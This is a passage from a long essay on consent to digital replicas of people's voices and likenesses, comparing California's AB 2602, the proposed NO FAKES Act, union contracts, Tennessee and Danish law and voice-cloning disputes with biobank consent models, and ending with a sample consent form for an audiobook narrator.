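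AB 2602 also applies to older contracts if the replica's new performance is recorded on or after 1 January 2025. A studio therefore cannot assume that a vague clause from 2015 permits a new replica performance now.

The weakest part of the law is that it accepts a lawyer's involvement in place of a description of the intended uses. A lawyer can warn the actor that a clause is open-ended and can ask for more money. But when she signs, her lawyer knows no more than she does about what the publisher will want in eight years, and his job usually ends then. Mikkelsen and colleagues thought broad consent was acceptable only if someone keeps checking new uses against it. A union is better suited to do this than a lawyer because it can bring grievances and renegotiate the terms every few years.

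### Licences under the NO FAKES Act

The United States has no general federal law on replicas, so people rely on state laws, which vary. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would give every individual the right to authorise the use of digital replicas of her voice or visual likeness. She could license this right but not sell it outright during her lifetime. The Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 rewrite adds that creditors cannot take the right from her in bankruptcy.

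A licence from a living adult would have to be in writing and signed by that person. The bill originally allowed an "authorized representative" to sign instead, but the committee removed that option for living adults. An agent could still negotiate the deal.

The licence would also need a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses of the replica, the same phrase as in California's AB 2602. Neither the bill nor the California law defines it. Most real clauses, such as "promotional and educational material", will fall somewhere between "audiobooks published by this company", which would surely be specific enough, and "all purposes now known or later devised", which surely would not. The Havasupai consent form shows why such clauses are hard to judge, because its phrase "behavioral/medical disorders" also looked like a description.

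Finally, the licence could last no more than ten years. The bill makes a licence valid "only to the extent" that it stays within this limit, which suggests that a court would shorten a 30-year licence to ten years rather than cancel it. The actor could sign another when it ended. This is a crude answer to the problem that Ploug and Holm called expiry, since the licence would end on a fixed date whether or not anything had changed, but nobody would have to decide when the change had become large enough. Ten years is also a long time for this technology, since ten years ago no system available to the public could clone a voice from three seconds of speech.

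Replicas that a licence authorised could stay in use on the same terms after the licence expired. For example, the publisher could go on selling an audiobook it had generated in the ninth year, but could not use the actor's voice for a new one in the eleventh.

None of these licence requirements would apply if a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas governed the licence. A union could then agree to a 20-year term, or to a looser description of uses, on behalf of its members. This exception is broader than California's. Under AB 2602, representation by a union whose agreement has suitable terms can keep a vague clause enforceable, but there is no time limit for the union to waive. Unlike AB 2602, the bill makes no exception for people represented by a lawyer, so hiring one would not excuse a vague description.

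Where a licence or contract covers the conduct, the bill would impose liability only if the parties made the agreement after the bill became law. An actor who signed away her voice "in perpetuity" in 2019 would therefore have to rely on state law.

### What the bill would forbid, and where it stands

Under the Senate bill to protect name, image, likeness and voice, a person would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, or for offering the public a product or service designed mainly to produce replicas of specifically identified people without permission. Recording a replica and keeping it on a hard drive would not make someone liable. A law firm's summary, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026), describes the liability more broadly, as applying to those who "produce or distribute" an unauthorised replica.

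The committee's rewrite made it clearer that the right covers using a replica rather than making one. The original version gave each person the right to authorise the use of her voice "in a digital replica", which could be read as covering the moment of copying. The version the committee reported gives her the right to authorise "the use of a digital replica". The sponsors' exclusions for news, parody and similar speech changed similarly, from replicas "produced or used" to replicas "used".

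The publisher could therefore train a dedicated model of the actor without asking her, play its output in meetings and decide later whether to seek a licence. If it offered that model to the public as a way to generate her voice, it would risk liability even before a customer used it. A general cloning tool such as Qwen3-TTS works on almost anyone and is not designed around a particular person, so its developer would normally be protected from liability, unless the developer knowingly promoted it as a way to copy a named person without permission.

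The actor would also have to show that the publisher actually knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. The same test would apply to any business other than an online platform. A liable business would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing the replica, or the actor's actual losses plus the business's profits if these came to more. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work. Labelling the voice as AI-generated would not be a defence.

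The protection covers voices and visual likenesses, so it would not apply to a chatbot that wrote in the actor's style without reproducing the actor's voice or face.

The NO FAKES Act is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, although Donaldson reports that some senators were worried about its effect on free speech. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up a companion bill by late June. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It was still before Congress on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, published an essay urging members to pass it (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

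### What the actors' union negotiated

Both the California law and the federal bill defer to union agreements, so the terms of those agreements matter a great deal. SAG-AFTRA's most influential terms come from the film and television contract that ended the 2023 strike and ran until 30 June 2026. The California committee described AB 2602 as building on that settlement.

The 2023 contract distinguished two kinds of replica. A producer makes an "employment-based" replica with the performer's participation, usually by scanning her during a job. An "independently created" replica comes from existing material, such as old films, and the performer need not be present or know about it. The contract required consent for both. A rule that covered only scanning sessions would not have applied to replicas made from a studio's archive.

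For an employment-based replica, the producer normally had to give 48 hours' notice of the scan. The consent had to be clear and conspicuous and include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. It had to be in a separate document or in a part of the contract that the performer signed or initialled separately. To use the replica in another project, the producer needed new consent with a new description. If the producer used the replica in place of the performer's work on the original production, it generally had to pay the performer for the days they would otherwise have worked.

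This is the closest the entertainment industry has come to specific consent in the biobank sense. It is more practical for studios than for biobanks because a studio has far fewer films to seek consent for than a biobank has studies, the performer usually has an agent who is easy to reach, and both sides expect to negotiate over money anyway. The cost of asking again is a strong objection to specific consent in medicine, but it is small compared with the cost of a film.

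SAG-AFTRA's 2025 agreement with video-game companies came closer to dynamic consent by letting performers suspend their consent to the generation of new material during a strike. Without that provision, a company could use replicas of striking actors' voices to generate new material. But performers have this power only during a strike, so it does not give an individual performer a general right to withdraw consent.

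Union terms bind only the employers who have signed them. They do not bind a stranger with a downloaded model, and they may not help the actor in the audiobook case if her publisher has no agreement with the union. A majority vote for a contract also does not show that each member approves of every term. An actor who objects to all cloning may still prefer a job with these terms to no job, so her consent to the particular replica still matters.

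### Rights without rules for the contract

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, added voice to the state's existing protection for a person's name and likeness. It covers simulations of a person's voice as well as recordings of the real one. Someone can be liable for knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public, or for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

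The Act strictly prohibits use without consent but sets few standards for the consent itself. It does not require a description of uses, a lawyer or a time limit. Tennessee also treats the right as property that its owner can freely assign, so a singer could transfer it entirely. The federal bill would not allow that during her lifetime. Someone who signed a bad contract gets rather little of the strong protection that the Act gives people with no contract. According to Donaldson, the NO FAKES Act would leave the Tennessee law in place.

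In July 2025, Denmark's government published for consultation a draft change to copyright law that would require anyone to get a person's consent before publicly sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of that person's characteristics, such as voice or appearance. The protection would apply to everyone, and a separate provision would cover imitations of artists' performances. The government intended the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026.

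Like Tennessee's law, the Danish draft focuses on whether the person consented at all. It does not specify what an agreement must contain, so a Danish actor who had signed a vague release would have to argue about its meaning under ordinary contract law. The draft covers sharing an imitation, so building a model in private would not breach it.

In November 2026, the British actors' union Equity called for new "personality rights" over voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness in an open letter to Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary. Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, the petition page that carries the letter, showed 5,000 signatures on 25 November. Five days later, Bryant (2026) reported more than 6,000 in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*. At the time of the letter, Equity's film and television members were voting on a new agreement with producers that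 includes protections on digital scanning, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*.

The signatories want more protection than the American bill would provide. They want it to cover mannerisms and movements, which would include an animated character that walked and gestured like a known actor but had a different face. They also want to prevent people from making malicious replicas of them, not only from publishing such replicas.

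British law gives performers rights over recordings of their performances, lets celebrities sue over false endorsements, and regulates personal data, so the claim that there are currently "no protections in place" is too strong. But none of these protections gives people a general right to their own voice, and each leaves gaps. A convincing imitation can be made without copying a recording, and an unknown person will struggle to show that the public thought she was endorsing something.

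The letter is a demand for a right, not a draft law, and it does not define valid permission. It also describes replicas as "unauthorised" in some places and "malicious" in others. The difference would matter a great deal in legislation, because a company can copy someone without permission but with no malice, perhaps while believing that it has a contract.

### Two speakers and their old recordings

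Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, recorded her voice in 2021 for ReadSpeaker, which sells synthetic voices. She has said she understood the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning, including software that reads text aloud. In 2025, she discovered that "Iona", the synthetic announcer on ScotRail's trains, was based on her voice. Iona announced stations Potter had never been asked to read out, and ScotRail did not need to hire her.

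ReadSpeaker said that its contract with Potter covered the use of her voice and that it had already addressed her concerns through her lawyer. ScotRail treated the dispute as a matter between Potter and its supplier. Equity supported her, and in August 2025 ScotRail said it would replace the voice. That gave Potter part of what she wanted, but it did not settle whether her contract with ReadSpeaker had allowed the announcements.

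Both sides may be describing the agreement honestly. Potter knew that a machine would speak in her voice, and a station announcement is text that software reads aloud. If the contract permitted text-to-speech products in general, ReadSpeaker has a case based on the wording. If it described accessibility and e-learning as the intended uses, a railway's public-address system is a new use and needed a new agreement. Under Dougherty's account of disclosure, it would also matter whether ReadSpeaker already expected to sell the voice to customers of this kind, and whether Potter would have refused if she had known.

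This is harder to manage than the audiobook case because the supplier stands between the speaker and the customer. ReadSpeaker dealt with Potter, but ScotRail chose the words. A customer who buys a voice from a catalogue may never see the speaker's contract, and the speaker may never find out who bought the voice. With a yearly report of the kind Mikkelsen and colleagues recommend for biobanks, Potter would have learned about ScotRail's use of the voice before a passenger could mention it.

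Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, believed they were agreeing to much narrower uses of their voices. According to their complaint, each accepted work through the freelance marketplace Fiverr from a client who turned out to be connected with Lovo, a company that sells AI voices. Lehrman's client told him that the recordings were for "academic research purposes only". Sage's client said that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Both clients gave assurances that the recordings would only be used internally.

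In 2023, the two heard a voice like Lehrman's on a podcast about AI and the entertainment industry. They traced it to Lovo, which they say was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They sued in 2024 for themselves and other actors in the same position.

In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed part of the case but let the claims for breach of contract go forward, because the clients' messages had set limits on the use of the recordings. He also allowed claims under New York's consumer-protection law and its Civil Rights Law, which requires written consent before a business uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade. He rejected Lovo's argument that the Civil Rights Law did not extend to a digital clone.

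Copyright helped the actors less. American copyright law protects particular recordings but lets people make new ones that merely imitate their sound. The judge rejected the claim that the clones' output infringed copyright, but let the actors pursue a claim that Lovo had used some of Sage's actual recordings without permission. He dismissed the claim about training because the complaint had not adequately explained how training infringed copyright, and he let the actors amend it. His ruling assumed that the facts in the complaint were true, as judges must at that stage, so it did not establish that Lovo had done what the actors alleged.

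If Lehrman and Sage's allegations are right, the case that their consent was invalid is much simpler than Potter's, because they were told a false purpose, while Potter knew the purpose and disputes which uses it covers. A client who says "academic research" while planning a commercial voice has not obtained consent for the commercial voice.

California's new law, AB 2602, would not have been the obvious remedy for Lehrman, Sage or Potter, even if they had worked there. The law voids a vague clause that permits a replica. Lehrman and Sage say they never agreed to a replica, so by their account there was no such clause. Potter did agree to a synthetic voice, but if her contract described the uses as she remembers, the clause would stand and her complaint would be that ReadSpeaker went beyond those uses. In both situations, the requirement to describe uses helps mainly by leaving written evidence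 that a speaker can cite if her voice is used somewhere she didn't agree to, such as on a train.

### How these rules compare with biobank consent

The comparison in the table is loose, because biobanks and entertainment lawyers solve different problems. A voice licence resembles a biobank's specific consent in that any use it doesn't describe needs a new agreement. But one signature on a licence can cover several described uses, which specific consent would not allow.

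Laws that require consent without specifying what it must contain let the parties agree to broad consent without the safeguards its defenders insist on. None of the legal regimes here gives individuals dynamic consent, which would let them keep adjusting their choices over time, although a company could offer it voluntarily.

These laws also protect people unevenly when someone makes a model. A rule about publication covers the harm the public sees without policing what people do on their own computers. But the actor has less bargaining power once the publisher has a finished model of her, because the publisher can threaten to wait, to use a similar voice or to sell the company along with the file. She would do better to negotiate before training starts, but most of these laws give her no right to insist on that. Data-protection law may give her some control over the recordings themselves.

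| Regime | What consent requires | Closest biobank model | Acts it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2602 | A reasonably specific description of uses, or a qualifying lawyer or union | Specific consent, but a represented person can agree to something broader | Contract terms that allow someone to create and use a replica; it does not itself ban making a model |
| NO FAKES Act, still a bill | Her signature, described uses and a limit of ten years, unless a union agreement on replicas applies | Specific consent with an expiry date | Making replicas public, and offering the public products designed to copy identified people; not private training |
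| SAG-AFTRA film and television contract, 2023 | Separate, conspicuous consent with described uses, and new consent for another project | Specific consent | Making and using replicas, but only by employers bound by the contract |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Authorisation, with no prescribed description or time limit | None required; the parties may agree to broad consent without oversight | Using or publishing a voice or likeness, and distributing tools made mainly to copy a particular person; not private training |
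| Denmark, 2025 draft | Consent, with no prescribed content | None required; the parties may agree to broad consent without oversight | Making imitations available to the public |
| Equity's letter, a proposal | Not yet specified | None yet | Making malicious replicas, as well as using them |

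## What consent to being modelled must cover

A publisher that doesn't want to ask its actor before every new use can borrow an argument from medicine. Broad consent is acceptable in a well-run biobank, and modelling a person resembles biobank research in the ways that matter. So the actor can agree once to uses described in outline and let the publisher decide the rest.

Defenders of broad consent made a good case for using it in biobanks if certain conditions hold. The publisher's argument therefore depends on how many of those conditions also hold for voices and faces.

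### Where the comparison fails

A biobank can replace a donor's name with a code without losing much scientific value, because researchers can study her blood without knowing who she is. A replica is meant to sound or look like a particular person, so removing her name does little to conceal her identity. The replica of Gayanne Potter's voice that ScotRail used for announcements was called Iona, but anyone who knew her voice could still recognise it. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think that even their models of chess players, which produce only moves, cannot be fully anonymised.

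The source of the risk also differs. For Mikkelsen and colleagues, it lay mainly in how the biobank was run, but with a voice model most of it comes from how the model is used. The publisher could keep the actor's model on a perfectly secure server and still have it read a betting advertisement or a political message. An outline of the publisher's procedures would not tell her what people will hear her voice saying and on whose behalf, which she most needs to know.

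When a model of a particular person causes harm, that person bears it. People attribute the replica's mistakes to the person it reproduces. A study of stored blood usually reports on groups, although the Havasupai case shows that members of a small group can be harmed too. The person modelled can also be harmed without anyone misusing the model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give a mild example from chess, where opponents could practise against a popular model of one player and beat the real player more often.

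Most companies have no outside body that checks new uses against the original consent, and university ethics boards do not always require consent. *Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025) discusses a study of misinformation whose researchers downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 social media users to simulate their behaviour. The ethics board approved the study and decided that explicit consent was unnecessary because the data were public. Brooke objects that a public post is different from a working replica of the person who wrote it, because the replica predicts and acts out what that person would do next.

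In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), researchers trained models on posts by politicians and replies by ordinary users of X, and acknowledged that these people had not explicitly agreed to it. They argued that nobody can show that a simulation is realistic without comparing it with real individuals. That is a good reason to want real people's data, but it doesn't explain why the researchers could not have asked permission to use it, at least from the politicians.

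The actor is selling something to the publisher, and she has no particular reason to let it decide afterwards what it bought. Her position differs from that of a volunteer helping future patients, although the publisher's audiobooks may also do some public good, for instance for people who cannot read print.

The publisher could meet the remaining conditions. It could explain who controls the model, send her a yearly list of uses, appoint an independent reviewer and let her withdraw, although removing her voice from a trained model is harder than destroying a blood sample. But it cannot make a recognisable voice anonymous or make an advertisement carry the same risk as a novel.

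### A research archive of simulated people

A defender of broad consent might answer that these objections apply to publishers, not to broad consent itself. A university could keep models of people the way a biobank keeps blood, with outside review, restricted access and no commercial use. Brooke proposes a similar arrangement, in which people donate their data to repositories used only for non-commercial academic research. Brooke would add dynamic consent, so that people could withdraw from future studies.

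The nearest real example is an archive at Stanford University. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. The researchers simulated a participant by putting the person's interview and survey answers into a language model's prompt, leaving out the answers they wanted to predict, and telling the model to respond as that person would.

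The simulations matched participants' own answers to survey questions 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% when given only demographic facts. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. In the economic games, the simulations did no better than guessing the average choice for everybody. The simulations model what people think and choose, and nobody would mistake their output for a recording of the participant.

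Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told participants that:

- the data would go into AI models meant to simulate how they might behave or answer survey questions;
- other researchers might get access to the data and the simulations, strictly for academic purposes;
- software would replace their names with pseudonyms, but personal details could still get out, and complete anonymity "remains challenging";
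- the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and might infer more about them than was possible when they signed;
- they could withdraw at any time, and the researchers would try to honour requests to remove data for 25 years after the study;
- the researchers would tell them about significant changes in the models' abilities that affected their privacy.

The researchers allow less access than participants agreed to. Academics can apply for the de-identified survey answers and the simulations' answers to the same questions. The researchers have not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and they say they will not use either commercially.

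This is a good consent procedure, and it meets most of the conditions that justify broad consent in biobanks. The archive has outside review and a research purpose, and participants are promised updates and can withdraw. Anonymity is its weakest point, because a life story can identify someone without her name. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes how a group of artists in Berlin obtained five years of one person's Google searches, with the identifying details removed, and reconstructed enough of her life to reach her with a personalised message on Instagram. Restricting access to the interviews therefore protects Stanford's participants more than the pseudonyms do.

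The archive also shows how much can change while the consent form stays the same. Park and colleagues first simulated their participants in 2024 with GPT-4o. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, and trained another model on participants' interviews and answers to predict other participants' answers. The interviews directly contained the answers to only about one survey question in ten, but they gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. A better model can draw more of these inferences from the same transcript, much as new sequencing methods can get more information from old blood samples. Participants had been warned about this, unlike most biobank donors in the 1990s, and the promised updates give them a chance to react.

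The line between academic and commercial work needs more attention. Three of the researchers went on to co-found Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. A fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth co-founded a different simulation company. Stanford keeps the data, and the consent allows only academic research with them. The companies therefore cannot use the interviews, but no consent form could stop the researchers from using what they learned from the study. Participants might reasonably want to know about any plans to start such companies. The researchers say there was nothing to disclose at the time, because they designed the study and collected the data before either company existed.

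The archive reply therefore succeeds, within limits. Broad consent to academic research on simulations that only answer questionnaires seems about as defensible as broad consent to research on blood. That consent would no longer be defensible if the archive gave the simulations voices and let the public talk to them, because the people modelled would then be identifiable and the risk would again depend on the use.

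The same technique can fail the conditions when it is used in a different setting. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes that organisations test planned restructurings on replicas of real employees, and it requires informed consent from the people whose data are used in the simulation. It describes such tests as ethically ambiguous, somewhere between modelling the employees and experimenting on them. An employer may know exactly who the participants are and can act on what it learns about them, so a broad consent form that would be acceptable at Stanford would be a poor one for a personnel department.

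### What has to be agreed separately

If one general permission is not enough, the publisher needs a list of questions. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models should count as tools for particular contexts, not as general-purpose technology. This suggests that the publisher should ask about the context as well as the copying. Nine matters need separate answers, because a reasonable person could agree to any one of them and refuse another.

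A consent form should first identify the recordings or writings to be used, since an actor who is happy to hand over finished narration may not want a company to use her outtakes or voicemail. Letters and messages also need the consent of other people, who wrote half of them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot of one member of the research team, built from ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with the real person and the chatbot at the same time and tried to tell which was which. Thirteen got it right, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, although with only 20 rounds the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell them apart. The person modelled had agreed, but could not agree on behalf of the people who had written the other messages. Wellyanto and colleagues note that when a commercial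 assistant connected to people's message archives, the strongest public objection was made on behalf of correspondents who had never agreed to it. Whoever builds the model has to remove the correspondents' messages or ask their permission to use them.

Making a model of a person needs permission separate from permission to record them. *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* (Sjøgren, 2024) reports that Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues have proposed that nobody should make a personalised language model of someone without that person's consent. This rule is stricter than most laws on replicas, and it is better because an actor, for example, should be able to negotiate before the model exists.

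A person asked to consent should also know whether the model will reproduce her faithfully, because permission to copy a voice doesn't obviously include permission to alter it. *AI Twin* (2026) describes a system for people learning English that combines the sound of the learner's own voice with a standard English accent, so that they can practise with a more fluent version of themselves. Its designers point out that the result may not reflect how the learner would naturally speak. A learner may find this encouraging, but an actor from Glasgow whose publisher smooths out her accent has lost part of what made the voice hers.

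Consent should above all specify how the model may be used. A company can use a model to find out things about a person, as well as for the more familiar purpose of reading or talking as them. It might ask a model of an actor how low a fee she would accept. She would have good reason to object, even though no audience would hear the answer and the company would have published nothing. A consent form that lists only kinds of publication would not cover this use.

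Consent must cover the model's audience, meaning both who operates it and who sees its output. Karpus and Strasser report that Daniel Dennett's agreement with the researchers who modelled him barred third parties from any access to the model. By contrast, anyone can use PSai, a model of the ethicist Peter Singer, on a public website, according to its creator in *Is that what I think like?* (Ghose, 2025). If a model is open to the public, some people will try to make it say something appalling, and others will simply believe what it says. In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) worried that students might rely on the Dennett model instead of reading his books.

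The person should decide whether the model may say things she never said. Almost every sentence a voice model speaks is new, so consent should cover different uses separately. A publisher may use an actor's voice model to repair words she has already recorded, to read a text she can see beforehand, or to speak sentences that a language model composes on the spot. She has less control over each of these uses than over the one before. People also differ in how they feel about watching themselves do something new. In *Mirroring the Past* (2026), participants learned history from a digital version of themselves. One felt more confident about learning the material after seeing a digital self that had mastered it, while another described "a familiar yet strange me doing things I have never done". Neither reaction is a mistake, so a company cannot work out what she would want without asking her.

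The problem in Potter's case was transfer to others. The form should state whether the publisher may license the model, sell it, or pass it on if another company buys the business. It also matters whether customers download the model or only send text to the publisher's server and get speech back, because the publisher can stop that service later but cannot recall a downloaded file.

Companies may present two requests as one when they ask to reuse an actor's recordings in later models. The first is to move her voice to better software, which updates the replica she agreed to, though the new version may do more than the old one. The second is to add her recordings to the training data of a general speech model, which makes her a small contributor to a system that produces speech for other people. She could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, or do the reverse if she needs money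 and dislikes being copied.

Consent must state separately how long it lasts for the recordings, the model and any finished replicas, because these need not end together. Dennett's agreement limited the model to his lifetime. The researchers deleted it after he died, in line with criteria for permissible replicas proposed by the philosophers Danaher and Nyholm. A time limit also helps prevent a model from staying in use after it no longer resembles the person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a client who knows a tutor through email and then receives a message in a quite different tone, because nobody updated the tutor's model.

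Payment comes last because it should depend on the other answers. Stanford's participants received $60 for the interview and first surveys and $30 for the second round, plus up to $10 each time from the games. That is reasonable for several hours of work when no one is selling the result. But a session fee would underpay an actor if the model replaces her next five jobs. Paying her for each use would be fairer, and she could also see from her royalty statements where people are using her voice. Biobank donors can only hope to find that kind of notice in a newsletter.

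### Can anyone know what a model of herself will say?

An actor whose modelled voice will read a novel can easily understand what she is agreeing to if the publisher shows her the text. She knows the words and only has to judge how they will sound. If the model will instead be used in a chatbot that talks to strangers, she cannot review what it will say in her voice before she signs, because those sentences do not exist yet.

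The Dennett model gives some idea of how hard it is to predict what a model of a person will say. Strasser and colleagues published several of its early answers to the same questions, with Dennett's permission. When they asked for his view on whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience, two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. None made the point that Dennett would probably have made, that the phrase is misleading. Even someone who had read the millions of words he wrote on the subject could not have predicted which answer the model would give on its next run.

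*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) put ten questions to Dennett and to a model trained on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. One question was whether anybody could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have none, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts identified this as his answer. Eleven picked one of the model's replies, which said that some robots already have beliefs.

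The experts had not misread Dennett. Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that Dennett was famous for arguing that even a chess computer has beliefs if treating it that way is the best means of predicting its moves. Dennett became more sceptical about AI late in life, but the model followed his earlier writing, which made up most of his work. Schwitzgebel calls such a replica a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. He adds that it should be possible to give recent work more weight, although relying too heavily on a small amount of text can make a model unstable.

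A person who agrees to a model "of her" may get a model of who she used to be if the source data are old. An actor who did gambling advertisements at 25 and regrets it at 50 has a practical reason to care which years the data come from. A consent form can specify those years, though it cannot list the exact replies the model will give. If valid consent required her to foresee those replies, nobody could consent to a conversational model.

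That standard seems too strict. As Manson argues about biobanks, a person can be well informed about a set of actions without knowing each one. Someone who buys a lottery ticket understands the purchase if she knows the odds, even though she cannot predict the winning number. But the actor would likewise need to know how often the chatbot will say something she would be ashamed of, and how bad it could get.

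Existing measurements do not show how likely a model is to embarrass the person it reproduces in open conversation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested models of real people, each built from more than 500 of the person's own answers. The models' answers correlated only weakly with the person's later answers, averaging 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The Stanford simulations, which used richer material and a newer model, did considerably better. But both projects scored answers to surveys and experiments, where a model has much less room to embarrass someone than it does in open conversation.

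The obvious remedy is to let her try the model first. This helps, but simple arithmetic shows how far. Suppose she would object to a fraction *p* of the chatbot's replies. The chance that she reads *n* replies and finds nothing wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the person being modelled reads 100 of the model's replies and objects to none, she can be 95% confident that she would object to no more than about 3% of its replies overall. In a service that gives 10,000 replies a month, that could mean nearly 300 she would object to. The calculation assumes that strangers will ask the same sorts of questions as the publisher's testers, but some strangers will be trying to cause trouble.

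A preview may also make her trust the model more than she should. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to build AI agents to represent their preferences about household energy. Each participant filled in a survey, and a language model used the answers to draft a description of them. Participants then corrected the description and tested the agent in an interview. Most came to feel that the agent represented them well, and some thought it put their preferences better than they could.

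Fell then gave the same five scenarios to the participants and, separately, to their agents. The agents' answers only partly matched the participants'. The agents were also more decisive than the participants and differed much less from one another. Fell argues that taking part in the design produced trust while hiding the errors, and he calls this process an "overtrust engine". Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this is. Most people also have no firm opinions about energy tariffs, so they can easily accept an agent's view as their own. An actor who heard her own voice recommend a casino would be harder to mislead. But a chatbot will mostly talk about matters on which she has never formed a view, and on those she is in much the same position as Fell's participants.

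Asking people to answer a question before they see the model's prediction could help them notice where it differs from them. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), 88 people who do small online tasks for pay tested AI models that filled in surveys for them. Each worker answered a question independently before seeing the model's prediction. A person who reads the prediction first might persuade herself that she agrees with it. The designers would leave this step out of a working product, since the product is meant to save people from answering. A company could still use it once, before asking for consent.

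Meeting the model also lets a person find out how she feels about it, which is difficult to guess in advance. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, randomly assigned 180 people to chat with a generic AI counsellor or with one of two versions of a chatbot that imitated how they talk and support their friends. People who talked to their own clones were more engaged and mostly positive, particularly if they found the clone believable. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), people who heard clones of their own voices were amused, "weirded out", scared or impressed, and they reacted more favourably to one company's clones than to another's. About half of the responses favoured a robotic-sounding clone, because a listener could tell that it was not human.

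A poor likeness can be worse than none, and a close one can also be unwelcome. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) had people review profiles that an AI had inferred about them, along with replies written from those profiles. They generally preferred these replies to generic ones, but below a certain level of accuracy they preferred the generic ones, because they felt misrepresented rather than just left out. The woman whose searches the Berlin artists reconstructed found the result strikingly accurate when an actress performed it for her. She ended the meeting because she could no longer separate her own memories from the performance.

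In nearly all of these studies, people met a model of themselves briefly and by choice, and no customer or employer was relying on it. The studies are good evidence that reactions vary and depend on the particular system, but much weaker evidence of how someone would feel after a year of strangers talking to her replica. The actor should therefore hear the actual model before she commits, and be able to reconsider after it has been in use for a while.

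Approving each output individually gives the person being modelled more protection than any preview. Dennett had this arrangement with the researchers, who shared particular answers only with his explicit permission. It worked because they wanted to publish a few paragraphs in academic papers. It would work equally well for an advertisement, which is short and needs someone's approval anyway.

An actor cannot approve her chatbot's replies in a live conversation before they are given, because the caller is waiting. She can only check them afterwards. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulated programmers from recordings of their work with AI coding tools, asked each participant to read replays and mark every message from the "simulated you". Marking replies like this would show the actor what her chatbot has been telling people and let the publisher correct it, but only after callers have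 heard the replies.

For conversation, consent has to rest on limits the actor can understand beforehand. The publisher could restrict the chatbot to questions about its books and have it decline everything else. It could also keep transcripts for her to read and agree to switch the chatbot off within a day if she asks. Similarly, all the participants in Fell's study initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their explicit permission. A right to stop the chatbot probably protects the actor better than another hundred sample replies would, because it also covers mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

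### The actor's consent form

Suppose the audiobook publisher now writes a proper consent form for making a voice model from the actor's ten hours of recordings and using it to narrate more books. The terms in the middle column are examples, and another actor might negotiate different ones. The right-hand column lists the uses for which the publisher would have to ask the actor again.

| Item | What she agrees to now | What needs a new request |
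|---|---|---|
| Source data | The ten hours of finished studio recordings | Outtakes, private messages and recordings from other jobs |
| Making the model | One dedicated voice model, stored apart from other systems | A model of her face or writing; any change to her accent or apparent age |
| Kinds of use | Narrating the publisher's audiobooks | Advertisements, a chatbot, and predicting her own choices |
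| Audience | Named staff operate the model; the public hears finished books | Letting customers type text for her voice to read |
| New sentences | The text of each book she has seen and accepted, and small corrections to it | Any text that she cannot see first |
| Transfer | None, apart from a hosting company that stores the file | A licence, a sale of the model, or use by a new owner of the business |
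| Later models | Rebuilding her own voice model with newer software, once she has heard and accepted a sample | Training a general speech model |
| Duration | Three years of new narration; finished books stay on sale | Any narration after that |
| Payment | A fee for making the model and a further fee for each finished hour | A separate price for each new use |

All three uses the publisher first had in mind need a new request. The advertisements are the simplest. The publisher sends her the script, the product's name and the price, and she accepts or refuses that campaign. Her agreement to one bank's advertisement would not cover another bank's, since she may object to a particular advertiser even if she is willing to advertise.

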